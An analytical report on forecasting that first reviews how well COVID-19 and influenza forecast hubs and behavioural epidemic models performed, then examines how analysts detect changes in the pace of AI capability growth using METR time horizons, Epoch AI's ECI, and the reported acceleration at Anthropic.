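The flat baseline, which never predicts a rise or a fall, outperformed most teams in both the rising and falling phases. Lopez and colleagues attribute this entirely to its wider prediction intervals. Many teams would have scored better with the same central forecasts and wider intervals, but this would not have given earlier warning of a surge.

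In Europe, case forecasts quickly lost value as the horizon lengthened. Sherratt, Gruson and colleagues (2023), in *Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations*, evaluated a hub covering 32 countries from March 2021 to March 2022. The ensemble's median relative WIS for cases rose from 0.62 one week ahead to 0.90 four weeks ahead, while for deaths it rose only from 0.69 to 0.76. Sherratt and colleagues note that COVID-19 usually passes from one person to the next in less than a week. A case forecast for more than two weeks ahead therefore covers several generations of infection, and it holds only if transmission and testing stay stable throughout.

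Turning points can be hard to forecast even when restrictions are stable. German and Polish restrictions changed little from January to April 2021, which made forecasting easier than before. But *National and subnational short-term forecasting of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* reports that forecasting teams struggled to predict the rebound in March, when the more transmissible Alpha variant took over.

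Influenza forecasters had the same trouble, according to *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons*. In 2022–23, coverage of the ensemble's 95% intervals for hospital admissions fell from 86% one week ahead to 78% four weeks ahead. While admissions were climbing and peaking between October and January, only one entry kept its coverage above 80%. That entry relied on human judgement, but it had too few forecasts to qualify for the full-season comparison, so its result is weak evidence at most.

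### What an ensemble can and cannot fix

The European hub at first averaged its teams' forecasts and later switched to the median. Sherratt and colleagues compared the two methods over the whole year. For deaths one week ahead, the average scored 1.81 relative to the baseline and the median scored 0.61, where lower is better. A few extreme forecasts had made the average much less accurate. Weighting teams by their past accuracy made little difference to the median.

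A median protects against errors that only a few teams make. If most teams assume the current trend will continue, the median forecast will continue it too. This is probably why ensembles did well overall but missed the surges.

Cramer and colleagues warn against judging models only by their performance at turning points. A forecaster who predicted a sharp reversal every week would be wrong nearly all year, but would score very well in an evaluation restricted to the weeks when the trend reversed. A fair test also has to count false alarms, and it is hard to design a score that gives the right weight to both correctly predicted reversals and false alarms.

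### Did modelling behaviour help?

Only seven of the hub's 28 death models and three of its 26 case models explicitly assumed that distancing or other behaviour would change during the forecast period. But *Predictive performance of international COVID-19 mortality forecasting models* notes that many transmission models predicted far too much spread, even within four weeks, and suggests that this was because people and governments reacted before the projected growth could happen.

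Rahmandad and colleagues compared 490,210 forecasts of weekly deaths from 61 American models, some for 20 weeks ahead. Curve-fitting and machine-learning models were more accurate than most compartmental models over the first few weeks, but less accurate beyond four or five weeks. A flat forecast, which assumes that deaths stay at their current level, beat many models at various horizons. Their explanation is that people's reactions tend to bring R back to 1, which keeps deaths roughly steady.

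Rahmandad and colleagues then built a small SEIR model in which transmission falls as recent deaths rise, and people can become careful at one speed and relax at another. Its point forecasts for more than five weeks ahead ranked second among all the models. When they removed the reaction to deaths, it did worse than most of the hub's models. This is fairly strong evidence that the reaction improved the forecasts, since the rest of the model stayed the same. But they designed the model after the waves it was tested on had happened, and they acknowledge that hindsight probably helped.

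Gozzi, Perra and Vespignani (2025), in *Comparative evaluation of behavioral epidemic models using COVID-19 data*, compared three ways of representing behaviour. They tested each on the first wave in nine places, including London and Jakarta, by repeatedly forecasting weekly deaths over the next four weeks. The first model used Google mobility data to adjust contacts. The second moved susceptible people into a cautious group as reported deaths rose, and let them move back later. The third reduced transmission according to recent and cumulative deaths.

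The median relative WIS was 0.64 for the model with a cautious group, 0.67 for the mobility model and 0.83 for the third. About 70% of the cautious-group model's forecasts beat the flat baseline, compared with 60% and 58% for the other two. But the mobility model had the best median score in six of the nine places, and its lead over the cautious-group model was statistically clear in only three.

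Real mobility data gave surprisingly little advantage, partly because they stop on the forecast date. Gozzi and colleagues therefore had to assume that mobility would stay at its last observed level, which is another form of the constant-R assumption. The other two models could generate future changes in behaviour from the deaths they predicted. Mobility was also misleading in Bogotá and in Gauteng, South Africa, where people cut their movements early in 2020 but deaths still rose afterwards.

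This comparison tests different descriptions of behaviour against each other and against simple growth curves, so it doesn't measure how much less accurate an SEIR model is when it leaves behaviour out. It also used revised death counts, which are cleaner than those available at the time. Models with similar forecasts could still explain the epidemic differently. For Santiago de Chile, the mobility model gave an R0 of 4.2, while the other two gave values below 2.

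*Epidemic Forecasting and Behavioral Response Estimation with a Behavior-Coupled SEIR Model* (Hong, Das and colleagues, 2026) makes the missing comparison for four American states in the first year of the pandemic. In the model, a share x of the population keeps its distance, and transmission is the seasonal rate multiplied by 1 − x. The share grows when distancing has a higher payoff than not distancing, and a higher infection rate increases that advantage. The researchers inferred these payoffs from 120 days of hospital data and then forecast infections. The table compares the model's typical error with its typical error when x is fixed at zero.

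| State | Error over 60 days | Error over 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona | 56% lower | 42% lower |
| California | 47% lower | 31% lower |
| Texas | 34% lower | 50% lower |
| Colorado | 5% lower | 6% higher |

In the first three states, the standard model predicted a rapid decline and missed the resurgence. In Colorado, the assumed winter increase in transmission was enough to produce another wave, so modelling behaviour added little. The behavioural model still underestimated California's winter peak.

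These gains probably overstate the value of modelling behaviour. Hong and colleagues fitted four payoff parameters to each state's epidemic, while the standard model used only disease parameters from the literature and assumed that nobody kept their distance. A flat forecast would have been harder to beat. The table also covers only one forecast date in each of four states, and the states' epidemics were not independent.

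The estimated payoffs were also not as stable as Lucas's remedy requires. They implied a single large peak when estimated from 90 days of California data, but a series of shrinking waves when estimated from 120 days.

Behavioural models have had few real tests. Hong and colleagues cite a 2024 review of COVID-19 models in which behaviour responds to the epidemic, and only a quarter of the studies reviewed compared a forecast with what happened. The results so far suggest that such models help most over horizons of a month or more, when people have time to become more cautious and then relax. None shows that a model can reliably predict the week an epidemic will turn.

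### Projections that start with "if"

The US hub asked teams for unconditional forecasts, which should allow for all the ways policy and behaviour might change. Cramer and colleagues observe that most teams instead assumed a particular future, often without saying so. In a scenario projection, modellers state the assumption explicitly. They estimate what would happen if, for example, schools stayed closed until March, without predicting that they will.

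The COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, a separate American group, began this kind of work in December 2020. *Redefining pandemic preparedness*, a workshop report, describes 16 rounds of projections, each covering the next three months to two years. Each round usually varied two things, such as the speed of vaccination and whether a new variant arrived. Fast or slow vaccination, with or without the variant, would give four scenarios, and every team would run all four.

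Other scenarios set R directly. *Calibrating COVID-19 susceptible-exposed-infected-removed models with time-varying effective contact rates* gives two, both starting from Ireland's position on 11 November 2020. R stays at 0.9 in the first, while in the second it is 0.5 for three weeks and 1.4 afterwards, roughly as if a strict lockdown had ended in early December.

With one-week generation intervals, infections after three weeks would be at 73% of their starting level in the first scenario and 13% in the second. After seven weeks they would be at 48% in both, but falling in the first and growing by 40% a week in the second. A government that cared only about the number of infections at the end of December would have no reason to prefer either policy.

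A scenario almost never comes true exactly, so comparing its projection with the outcome mixes errors in the assumptions with errors in the model. *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* (Howerton, Contamin and colleagues, 2023) assessed US projections made between February 2021 and November 2022. According to *Combining models to generate consensus medium-term projections of hospital admissions*, it considered both how plausible the scenarios were and how well calibrated the models were.

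One way to separate errors in the model from errors in its assumptions is to compare the assumptions with what happened, and score the model only for the weeks in which the two were close. If R in Ireland had been 0.5 for three weeks and then 1.1, only the first three weeks of the second scenario would be a fair test of the model.

Analysts can also rerun the model with the actual values of R. With R at 1.1 in the last four weeks, the model would put infections after seven weeks at 18% of their starting level, rather than the 48% it originally forecast. If the real figure was close to 18%, the forecast was wrong because of its assumption about R, not because of the model. If it was 30%, the model was wrong as well.

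This works best for assumptions that someone can check independently, such as the number of vaccine doses given. It is nearly circular for R, because analysts would estimate the true R from the same case counts that the scenario projected. Assumptions about behaviour fall in between, because surveys and phone records measure some of that behaviour.

Analysts should also use the scenarios' assumptions to choose the most realistic one, before they look at its results. With enough scenarios, one will land near the outcome by luck. In the Irish example, an outcome of 48% after seven weeks would match both scenarios equally well, even though R was 0.9 in one and 1.4 in the other at the time.

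## How do analysts detect a change in the pace of AI capability growth?

Analysts turn AI test results into a series of scores, then fit lines or curves to the series and check whether the slope has changed. Either step can create a false change in slope or hide a real one. Analysts also have few data points. In Epoch AI's published scores for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), only four models set a record between March 2022 and April 2024.

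### From benchmark scores to a capability number

The method behind the ECI predicts each model's score on each benchmark from three numbers:

score = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b sets how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty.

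Ho and colleagues put GPT-4's capability at 1.60 and GPT-5's at 2.65 on their original scale, which Epoch AI then converted to ECI points. They fixed the difficulty of WinoGrande, an old test of common-sense reasoning, at 0 and its slope at 1, so their formula predicts that the two models score 83% and 93% on it. On a harder benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3, it predicts 23% and 88%. Because the same gain in capability can raise scores much more on one benchmark than on another, a run of sudden jumps on individual benchmarks is poor evidence that progress has sped up.

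Ho and colleagues fitted the formula by least squares to 1,324 scores, leaving out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks. The end of the series is the least certain part, as with recent case counts. Most models score near zero on the newest benchmarks, where the S-curve is almost flat, so the difficulty of those benchmarks is the hardest to estimate, and Ho and colleagues think they probably overestimate it.

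### From pass rates to a time horizon

METR estimates time horizons from about 230 tasks. Each model usually attempts each task eight times, and METR fits a logistic curve to its successes and failures:

probability of success = σ(β × (ln h − ln t))

Here t is the time a skilled human needs for a task, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, a model with a two-hour horizon completes 80% of 30-minute tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. If β is 0.5, the same model completes 80% of tasks only when they are as short as seven and a half minutes.

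In a March research note, METR (2026) tested how much the results depend on the analysis. Claude Opus 4.6, then the leading model on this measure, had a horizon of about 12 hours. That figure drops to nine hours if the model is credited with passing every task shorter than 15 minutes, because its occasional failures on easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower, so the curve reaches 50% success at a longer task length.

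| Change to the analysis | Effect on the 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count all attempts at tasks under 15 minutes as successes | Opus 4.6 falls from 12 hours to 9 |
| Leave out publicly available tasks | Opus 4.6 falls from 12 hours to about 7 |
| Use other reasonable curves | Up to 35% lower for recent models |
| Treat tasks longer than 8 hours as 8-hour tasks | 10–15% lower for recent models |
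| Correct for errors in the human times | Perhaps 30% lower for the best models, but anywhere from 0% to 60% |

METR considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than any of these analysis choices. It measures this uncertainty by refitting the curve to repeated random samples of its tasks and attempts. The resulting intervals often extend a factor of two in each direction.

An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor doesn't affect the doubling time. The errors in the table mostly affect the strongest models, so they can bend the end of the trend and look like a change in pace. In March, METR also corrected a fitting mistake, and the correction lowered recent horizons by up to 20%. If horizons double every four months, a 20% drop equals little more than a month of growth.

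Changing the tasks can alter the series too, much as a new testing programme alters case counts. In January, METR (2026) expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31. The estimated horizons changed, mostly because of the new task set and random variation between runs.

### Longer tasks that are hardly any harder

METR's formula assumes that doubling the human time always makes a task harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on METR's data for 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They replaced the straight line with a flexible curve, f, that converts human time into difficulty:

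log-odds of success = α − β × f(log₂ t)

Here α is the model's ability, and f is the same for all models. They found that difficulty rises fairly steadily over most of the range but hardly at all between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Growth in the horizon can appear to accelerate when doublings in one range need a smaller gain in ability than usual. Suppose ability improves at a constant rate and the horizon normally doubles every six months. Going from 2 to 30 minutes takes almost four doublings, or about two years at that pace. If each doubling in this range needs only a quarter of the usual gain in ability, the whole increase takes about six months. The doubling time would seem to fall from six months to six weeks, then return to six months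 once the horizon passes 30 minutes.

GPT-4 had a four-minute time horizon in 2023, and the best public models had reached about an hour by March 2025. The best models therefore crossed the flat stretch around the time of the suspected acceleration in 2024.

METR's published horizons mostly avoid the problem by accident. Because METR fits a straight line, its horizons, after rescaling, closely match Nguyen and Fithian's ability scores (R² = 0.996), and do so better than Nguyen and Fithian's own corrected horizons. METR's chart is therefore best read as a record of general ability at software tasks, expressed in hours, so the flat stretch alone is unlikely to explain the speed-up in 2024. The ECI, which does not use human times, also sped up, which makes that explanation even less likely.

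Nguyen and Fithian's method predicted held-out results better than a straight line on all 12 of their accuracy measures. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and the two methods nearly agree for the strongest models. The methods could diverge for those models as METR adds longer tasks, because the rise in difficulty with task length might flatten or steepen again beyond 30 hours.

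### How reliable is a detected break?

Ho and colleagues used simulated data to test a method for detecting sudden accelerations in AI capability growth. They generated benchmark scores for simulated models whose capability suddenly began to grow faster, while benchmarks kept getting harder at a constant rate. They then estimated capabilities from the scores and fitted a line with one change of slope, letting the data determine its date. They counted an acceleration as detected if the second slope was steeper than the first by more than a set factor.

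When all models sped up and noise was moderate, the method detected a doubling of the growth rate within two to three months. Increasing the noise from half the baseline level to four times the baseline made detection 4.1 times slower on average. The size of the acceleration mattered surprisingly little, as the method detected a fourfold acceleration only slightly sooner than a twofold or eightfold one.

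It also flagged accelerations that had not happened. In simulations with constant growth, the false positive rate averaged 38% and ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise and the observation period. Suppose the pace doubles in 10 of 100 periods and the method detects all 10. At the average rate, it would also raise about 34 false alarms in the other 90 periods, so fewer than a quarter of its alarms would be correct.

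False alarms are common partly because the method searches for the date that fits best. A few high scores near the end of a noisy series can produce a steep second slope. Ho and colleagues call their procedure ad hoc and recommend using it to flag possible accelerations for further investigation. They suggest that sequential testing methods, which control error rates as new data arrive, might work better.

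On real data, the method put the break in April 2024, with capability growing by 0.352 units a year before it and 0.689 afterwards. The ratio of 1.95 is just below the method's threshold of 2 for detecting an acceleration. In a later analysis, Epoch AI estimated that growth in the ECI sped up by 90% in April 2024, and that growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40% in October 2024.

Three months after that break, the faster trend was only about 0.08 units (two ECI points) above the old one. Epoch AI's uncertainty interval for a single recent model is often seven or eight points wide. Some of that error is probably shared by all models and cancels when analysts compare them, but expecting to detect a break within two to three months still looks optimistic for real data.

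Ho and colleagues also converted capability into a time horizon, in minutes:

time horizon = e^(3.69 × C_m − 4.58)

This gives a horizon of about four minutes for GPT-4 and three hours for GPT-5. The horizon doubles with every 0.19 units of capability, so the two slopes correspond to doubling times of 6.4 and 3.3 months. METR's original analysis had found a similar possible change in 2024, with the doubling time falling from seven months to four. The two results are not fully independent, because Ho and colleagues fitted the conversion to METR's horizons.

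The date of the break is less certain than the acceleration itself. OpenAI released o1-preview, the first widely used reasoning model, in September 2024, five months after the estimated break. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer. Suppose scores rose by 7 points a year, jumped by 4 when reasoning models arrived, and then rose by 14 a year. Two trend lines forced to meet without a jump would meet about seven months before the release. A method that doesn't allow jumps would therefore tend to date the break too early, which may have happened here.

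### One step or steady acceleration?

In April 2026, Epoch AI compared eight curves on four measures of capability: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on the machine-learning coding test WeirdML V2.

| Curve | What happens to the pace of progress |
|---|---|
| Straight line | Stays constant |
| Separate lines for reasoning and other models | Differs between the two types, with a possible jump |
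| Line with at most one break | Stays constant or changes once |
| Logarithmic acceleration | Keeps rising, but ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | Rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | Rises as a power of time |
| Exponential | Rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbola | Becomes infinite on a finite date |

Epoch AI ranked the curves by how well they predicted later models' results. In an expanding-window test, it fitted each curve to the earliest data, predicted the results that followed, then added one more observation and repeated the process. It chose its main measure, the prediction error over the next six months, in advance. It also repeated the analysis with different ways of selecting models and filling gaps between releases, partly because more frequent releases can make progress look faster.

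Three of the four measures had sped up. Separate lines for reasoning and other models predicted them best overall. These lines showed a one-off jump for reasoning models, followed by progress two to three times as fast. But several smoothly accelerating curves came close, and changing which data points were included could alter the ranking. The test also started only in 2024, so it mostly covered a single episode. The separate lines did best partly because of hindsight, since nobody could have fitted one for reasoning models before those models existed.

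A single straight line fitted the WeirdML index best. Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on tasks like WeirdML's, which give models only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools. But the index includes only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the analysis could easily have missed a break. The other three measures mainly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and developers can easily use reinforcement learning. Progress may have sped up less in other kinds of work.

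*WeirdML Time Horizons* estimates that AI models' time horizons on the WeirdML test doubled every 4.8 months between June 2023 and February 2026. The estimates rise from 1.9 hours for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 to 6.2 hours for o1-preview three months later. They then take 17 months to reach 38 hours, which is no faster than the growth in the year before June 2024. This looks more like a jump than a lasting acceleration, although the series has only ten models.

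A jump and a gradual acceleration are hard to tell apart because they can produce almost the same scores. In the earlier example, scores grow by 7 points a year for two years, jump 4 points, then grow by 14 points a year for two years. Starting from zero, they reach 46. The quadratic curve 4.5t + 1.75t², with t in years, also ends at 46 and never differs from the first path by more than 3 points, which is less than the uncertainty in many individual scores. If both trends continue, the forecasts differ by about 6 points after one more year and 16 points after two.

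Data on more models from the same period would help only a little, because a model's type and release date are closely linked. Ho and colleagues found that every model to set a record after October 2024 was a reasoning model. Waiting is the best way to separate the explanations, because the quadratic curve predicts a rising pace and the other explanation predicts a constant 14 points a year. Non-reasoning models released after o1 can also help, but training methods for the two types have increasingly overlapped.

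Moss (2026) argues in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* that METR's horizons alone are not enough to determine the shape of the trend. He also estimates that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too high, because tasks of the same length vary greatly in difficulty. He estimates that correcting this would shift forecasts by no more than about a year, since it would lower the whole series without changing its slope.

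### The record up to November 2026

On 20 November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models had reached a time horizon of 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

A doubling time of 3.6 months means growth of about tenfold a year. Early in 2026, *METR Time Horizons* had already estimated growth at that rate, up from about threefold annual growth before 2024. It forecast a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of spending on computing power. METR's November figure provides no evidence of a slowdown or of a second acceleration among public models. METR did find a further speed-up in its separate study of Anthropic.

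The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long tasks take humans, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. Including failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3. These errors move all the horizons in the same direction, so the slope of the trend hardly changes.

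The reanalysis could not test whether METR had given harder tasks to more skilled people. If METR had, the recorded times for those tasks would be shorter than a typical expert would need. METR would then be underestimating the horizons of the strongest models, and the true doubling time would be even shorter.

The ECI also shows no slowdown. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. By Ho and colleagues' conversion, this corresponds to a doubling time of 3.8 months, close to METR's estimate. In its newsletter of 11 November, Epoch AI reported a record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, five points above GPT-6 Astra and above the earlier trend. A year earlier, the record was 154, for Gemini 3 Pro, so the best score had risen by about 20 points. This may be the start of another acceleration, but the evidence depends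 heavily on a few recent models whose scores could still be revised.

The conversion is much less reliable for absolute horizons. It turns a score of 174 into about 124 hours, more than four times METR's highest figure. Ho and colleagues derived the formula from models far less capable than Fable 5.2, and since then METR has changed its tasks and Epoch AI has refitted the index.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a similar comparison with work inside AI companies. At 80% success, horizons inferred from the ECI were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than an extrapolation of METR's trend would predict. The comparison is good evidence that benchmark horizons overstate what models can do unaided in ordinary research, but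 weaker evidence about pace, because four months is a short period and staff may give AI models harder work as the models improve.

Models with equal ECI scores can also differ widely in practical ability. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on the ECI, but GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% against the standard expected of employees, 17 points below Fable 5.2. Progress in a particular job might therefore accelerate much more or less than the ECI does.

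### The plateau that had not arrived

In February 2026, a competing analysis used an S-shaped curve to predict that growth in AI capability would level off. For time horizons, such a curve has the form

h(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

where L is the ceiling, k is the initial growth rate, and t₀ is the date when the horizon reaches half the ceiling. Growth at first looks exponential. The proportional growth rate is k × (1 − h/L), so it falls by only 10% by the time the horizon reaches a tenth of its ceiling. Analysts would struggle to see such a small slowdown when individual horizons are uncertain by a factor of two.

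Capability did not level off in 2026. The horizon grows fastest, in hours per month, at half its ceiling. If Claude Opus 4.6, with its 12-hour horizon, had already passed that point in February, the ceiling would have been below 24 hours. By November the best public models had reached 27 hours on harder tasks, and METR's estimated doubling time was still short. The ECI record had also risen by about 20 points in a year.

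Comparing time horizons from different sets of tasks can suggest a slowdown. Growth from 12 to 27 hours over nine months implies a doubling time of 7.7 months, more than twice METR's estimate. Starting instead from Opus 4.6's 7 hours on private tasks gives 4.7 months. Neither estimate is sound, because METR changed the tasks between the measurements.

A fixed set of tasks can also create a false plateau. In March, METR had no tasks longer than 30 hours, so it could not have measured whether a model could do month-long projects.

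The ceiling could still be much higher. If it were 1,000 hours, the trend's growth rate would have fallen by less than 3% by the time a model reached a 27-hour horizon, which is far too little to detect in METR's data.

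## What drove the speed-up reported at Anthropic since October 2025?

METR attributes most of Anthropic's current acceleration to AI models that help with the research. But it could publish only part of its evidence, and that part does not rule out other explanations, such as a late gain from new training methods.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR published its assessment on 5 November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the investigation ran from 12 August to 29 October and occupied roughly two and a half people full-time. METR's team interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, headcount, AI use and the computing power used to train models. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse data.

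Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that METR relied heavily on Anthropic's own measurements because it did not have unrestricted access to the company's internal systems or unreleased models.

Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR kept the right to say when it had done so and whether a finding depended on the redacted material. Mowshowitz thinks the private case is stronger than the public report. That may be right, but METR also writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were very unsure what to make of it. Outsiders can't tell from the redactions whether the true acceleration is larger or smaller than the published estimate.

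### One estimate and its alternatives

The public evidence for the speed-up comes mainly from the AECI, Anthropic's internal capability index. METR estimates that scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 until then, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) puts the recent trend on METR's chart at about 29 points a year, which implies about 15 a year before October 2025.

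METR's broader conclusion, that progress has roughly doubled in speed, applies to well-specified tasks. Brinsa says in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment held this view. The Associated Press story *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Scripps News, 2026) left out the limit to well-specified tasks.

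Under other reasonable analysis choices, METR's estimate of the speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times. At the low end, growth would have risen from 15 points a year to about 17, a change too small to notice in one year of scores. The 95% interval would also be too narrow if METR chose October 2025 after seeing the data, because searching for a breakpoint makes false alarms more likely.

When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR offers two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' ability, in which case some of the later growth was only the scores catching up, and 1.9 is too high. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case the competitors' scores probably exaggerate earlier progress, and 1.4 is too low.

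Testing models on new tasks that no developer had trained for could help decide between the two readings. The first would be more likely if Anthropic's older models did better than their scores predict but its newer models did not, and the second if both did. When Epoch AI tested models on its own work, Fable 5.2 clearly beat a rival with about the same ECI score, which is slight evidence for the second reading.

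### Models the public cannot see

The estimate also depends on whether it includes unreleased models. Mythos is Anthropic's line of models above Opus, and a preview version appeared in the first half of 2026. Mowshowitz thinks the scores of unreleased models rule out a single jump in capability at Mythos with otherwise unchanged growth, which an analyst could argue for using public models alone. The newest of the unreleased models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

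Released models can show a jump in progress even when the underlying growth is steady. Suppose a company's best internal model gains 2 points every month. In January the company releases its best model, which scores 150. In March its best model scores 154, but it releases a smaller one that scores 151. In July it releases its best model again, which now scores 162. Public scores rise 1 point in the first two months and 11 points in the next four, so progress seems to have become more than five times as fast, even though the internal rate stayed the same.

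A public series also leaves out the newest internal models, much as a case count can miss the latest infections. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer published an article that mentioned an internal model with an AECI of 186.3. *Seth Lifland's Shortform* (Lifland, 2026) compares this with 179.4 for Fable 5.2, the best public model. At 29 points a year, the 6.9-point difference is almost three months of progress.

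A nowcast could not easily fill this gap. An AI company may delay a model because it is unusually capable, so the missing models tend to be the strongest, and some are never released.

If the delay stays at three months, the public learns of a speed-up three months late but still sees the correct growth rate. If the delay shrinks from six months to two over a year, the public sees 16 months of progress in 12, and growth looks a third faster than it is. If it lengthens from two months to six, the public sees only eight months of progress in 12, which would make a 50% speed-up look like steady growth.

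Adding unreleased models can introduce a different error if an analyst dates older models by their public release and the newest by the day staff could first use it. If staff had access three months before release, a year on the chart would contain 15 months of progress, and growth would look 25% faster. Expanding testing in the middle of an outbreak can distort growth estimates in a similar way. This error could not turn steady growth into a 1.9-fold acceleration, but it could explain the step from 1.7 to 1.9 if the AECI series mixes dates in this way.

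The extra models may also be less independent than they look. dprkay notes that two unreleased models have the same dates as public ones and scores only 1.6 to 1.7 points away, and infers that each pair shares an underlying model. If so, each pair is little more useful for estimating a trend than a single model would be.

dprkay tested the idea of a jump by redrawing METR's chart with a step at Mythos and a change of slope. The redrawn trend fits the scores quite well.

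| Analysis of the AECI | Growth compared with the earlier trend |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 times (1.5–2.8) |
| METR's other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR, all developers included | 1.4 times |
| dprkay, jump and new slope at Mythos | 1.63 times |
| dprkay, new slope ten weeks after an early Mythos version | 1.69 times |

These fits come from an amateur's reading of a published chart, so the second decimal is unreliable. But they suggest that a jump explains only part of the acceleration, which agrees with METR's rejection of a jump as the sole explanation.

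Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, lists ordinary causes that a jump could have had: chance, catching up after a period of low scores, and an unusually large increase in training compute. Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which suggests it was about five times as large. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* adds that growth might slow again once Anthropic's compute returned to its trend. METR has since said it is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Both accounts could be true if, as dprkay suggests, Mythos was on the compute trend and some of the Opus models around it were below that trend.

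### How much of the acceleration came from AI?

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but says this is substantially uncertain. If the pace has doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have made progress 1.8 times as fast. If the causes' effects multiply rather than add, the figure is 2^0.8, or about 1.7.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who are professional AI forecasters, also arrive at 1.7 in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the probability of such a speed-up by November below 4%. They concluded that the model was wrong and now expect fully automated AI research in 2027. Someone with more confidence in the model could instead take the mismatch as a reason to doubt the 80%.

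Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates what it would take for capability growth to double in speed. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. Capability grows through more training compute and better software. If each supplied half of the earlier growth and compute kept its earlier pace, software progress would have to become three times as fast for overall growth to double in speed. If software supplied two thirds, it would have to become 2.5 times as fast.

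Software progress needs both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress rises with the square root of labour, so tripling progress takes nine times as much labour. Cotra puts the increase in labour at 4 to 9 times, or about 10 times after allowing for easy ideas running out sooner when research goes faster.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which seems to confirm this. But in May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier survey of Anthropic staff and found the results weak evidence about risk, partly because the sample was small and people are poor at judging such effects.

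The estimate based on code output is lower. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that engineers each contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026, but warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a July note, METR (2026) calculated that if researchers used to spend half their time coding, eight times as much code would make them √8, or about 2.8, times as productive.

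By Cotra's reasoning, 2.8 times the labour would make software progress about 1.7 times as fast and overall progress 1.3 to 1.5 times as fast, which is less than METR's estimate for October. The two estimates may not conflict, because the calculation leaves out any help with work other than coding and the models improved after June. dprkay guesses that progress was about 1.5 times as fast for much of 2026 and reached 2 times only recently.

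### The case for a late training gain

The blogger nostalgebraist suggests in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that Anthropic may have sped up because the training method behind OpenAI's reasoning models reached it a year later, not because AI was speeding up research. On this account, the 2024 break in the overall ECI trend came from OpenAI, which had introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's models showed no break then, but they showed one of about the same size in late 2025, which is visible in the ordinary ECI without any internal data. Each company has therefore sped up once, by a factor of about two. Few people credit coding agents with the first break, because agents were poor in 2024, so they may not be needed to explain the second.

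The method, reinforcement learning, rewards a model for correct answers after its initial training on text. It can produce gains this large. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly equal results in initial training but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

This explanation also fits METR's figure of 1.4. When all developers are included, the earlier trend already contains OpenAI's acceleration, so Anthropic's later acceleration adds less to it.

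The timing fits this explanation poorly, because Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, eight months before the break. The explanation works only if Anthropic began using the method at scale much later, and outsiders don't know when it did. It also does little to explain why growth was still fast a year after the break. METR believes that AI is now the main reason, but Anthropic redacted METR's grounds for believing this. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR cited no decisive evidence of the cause.

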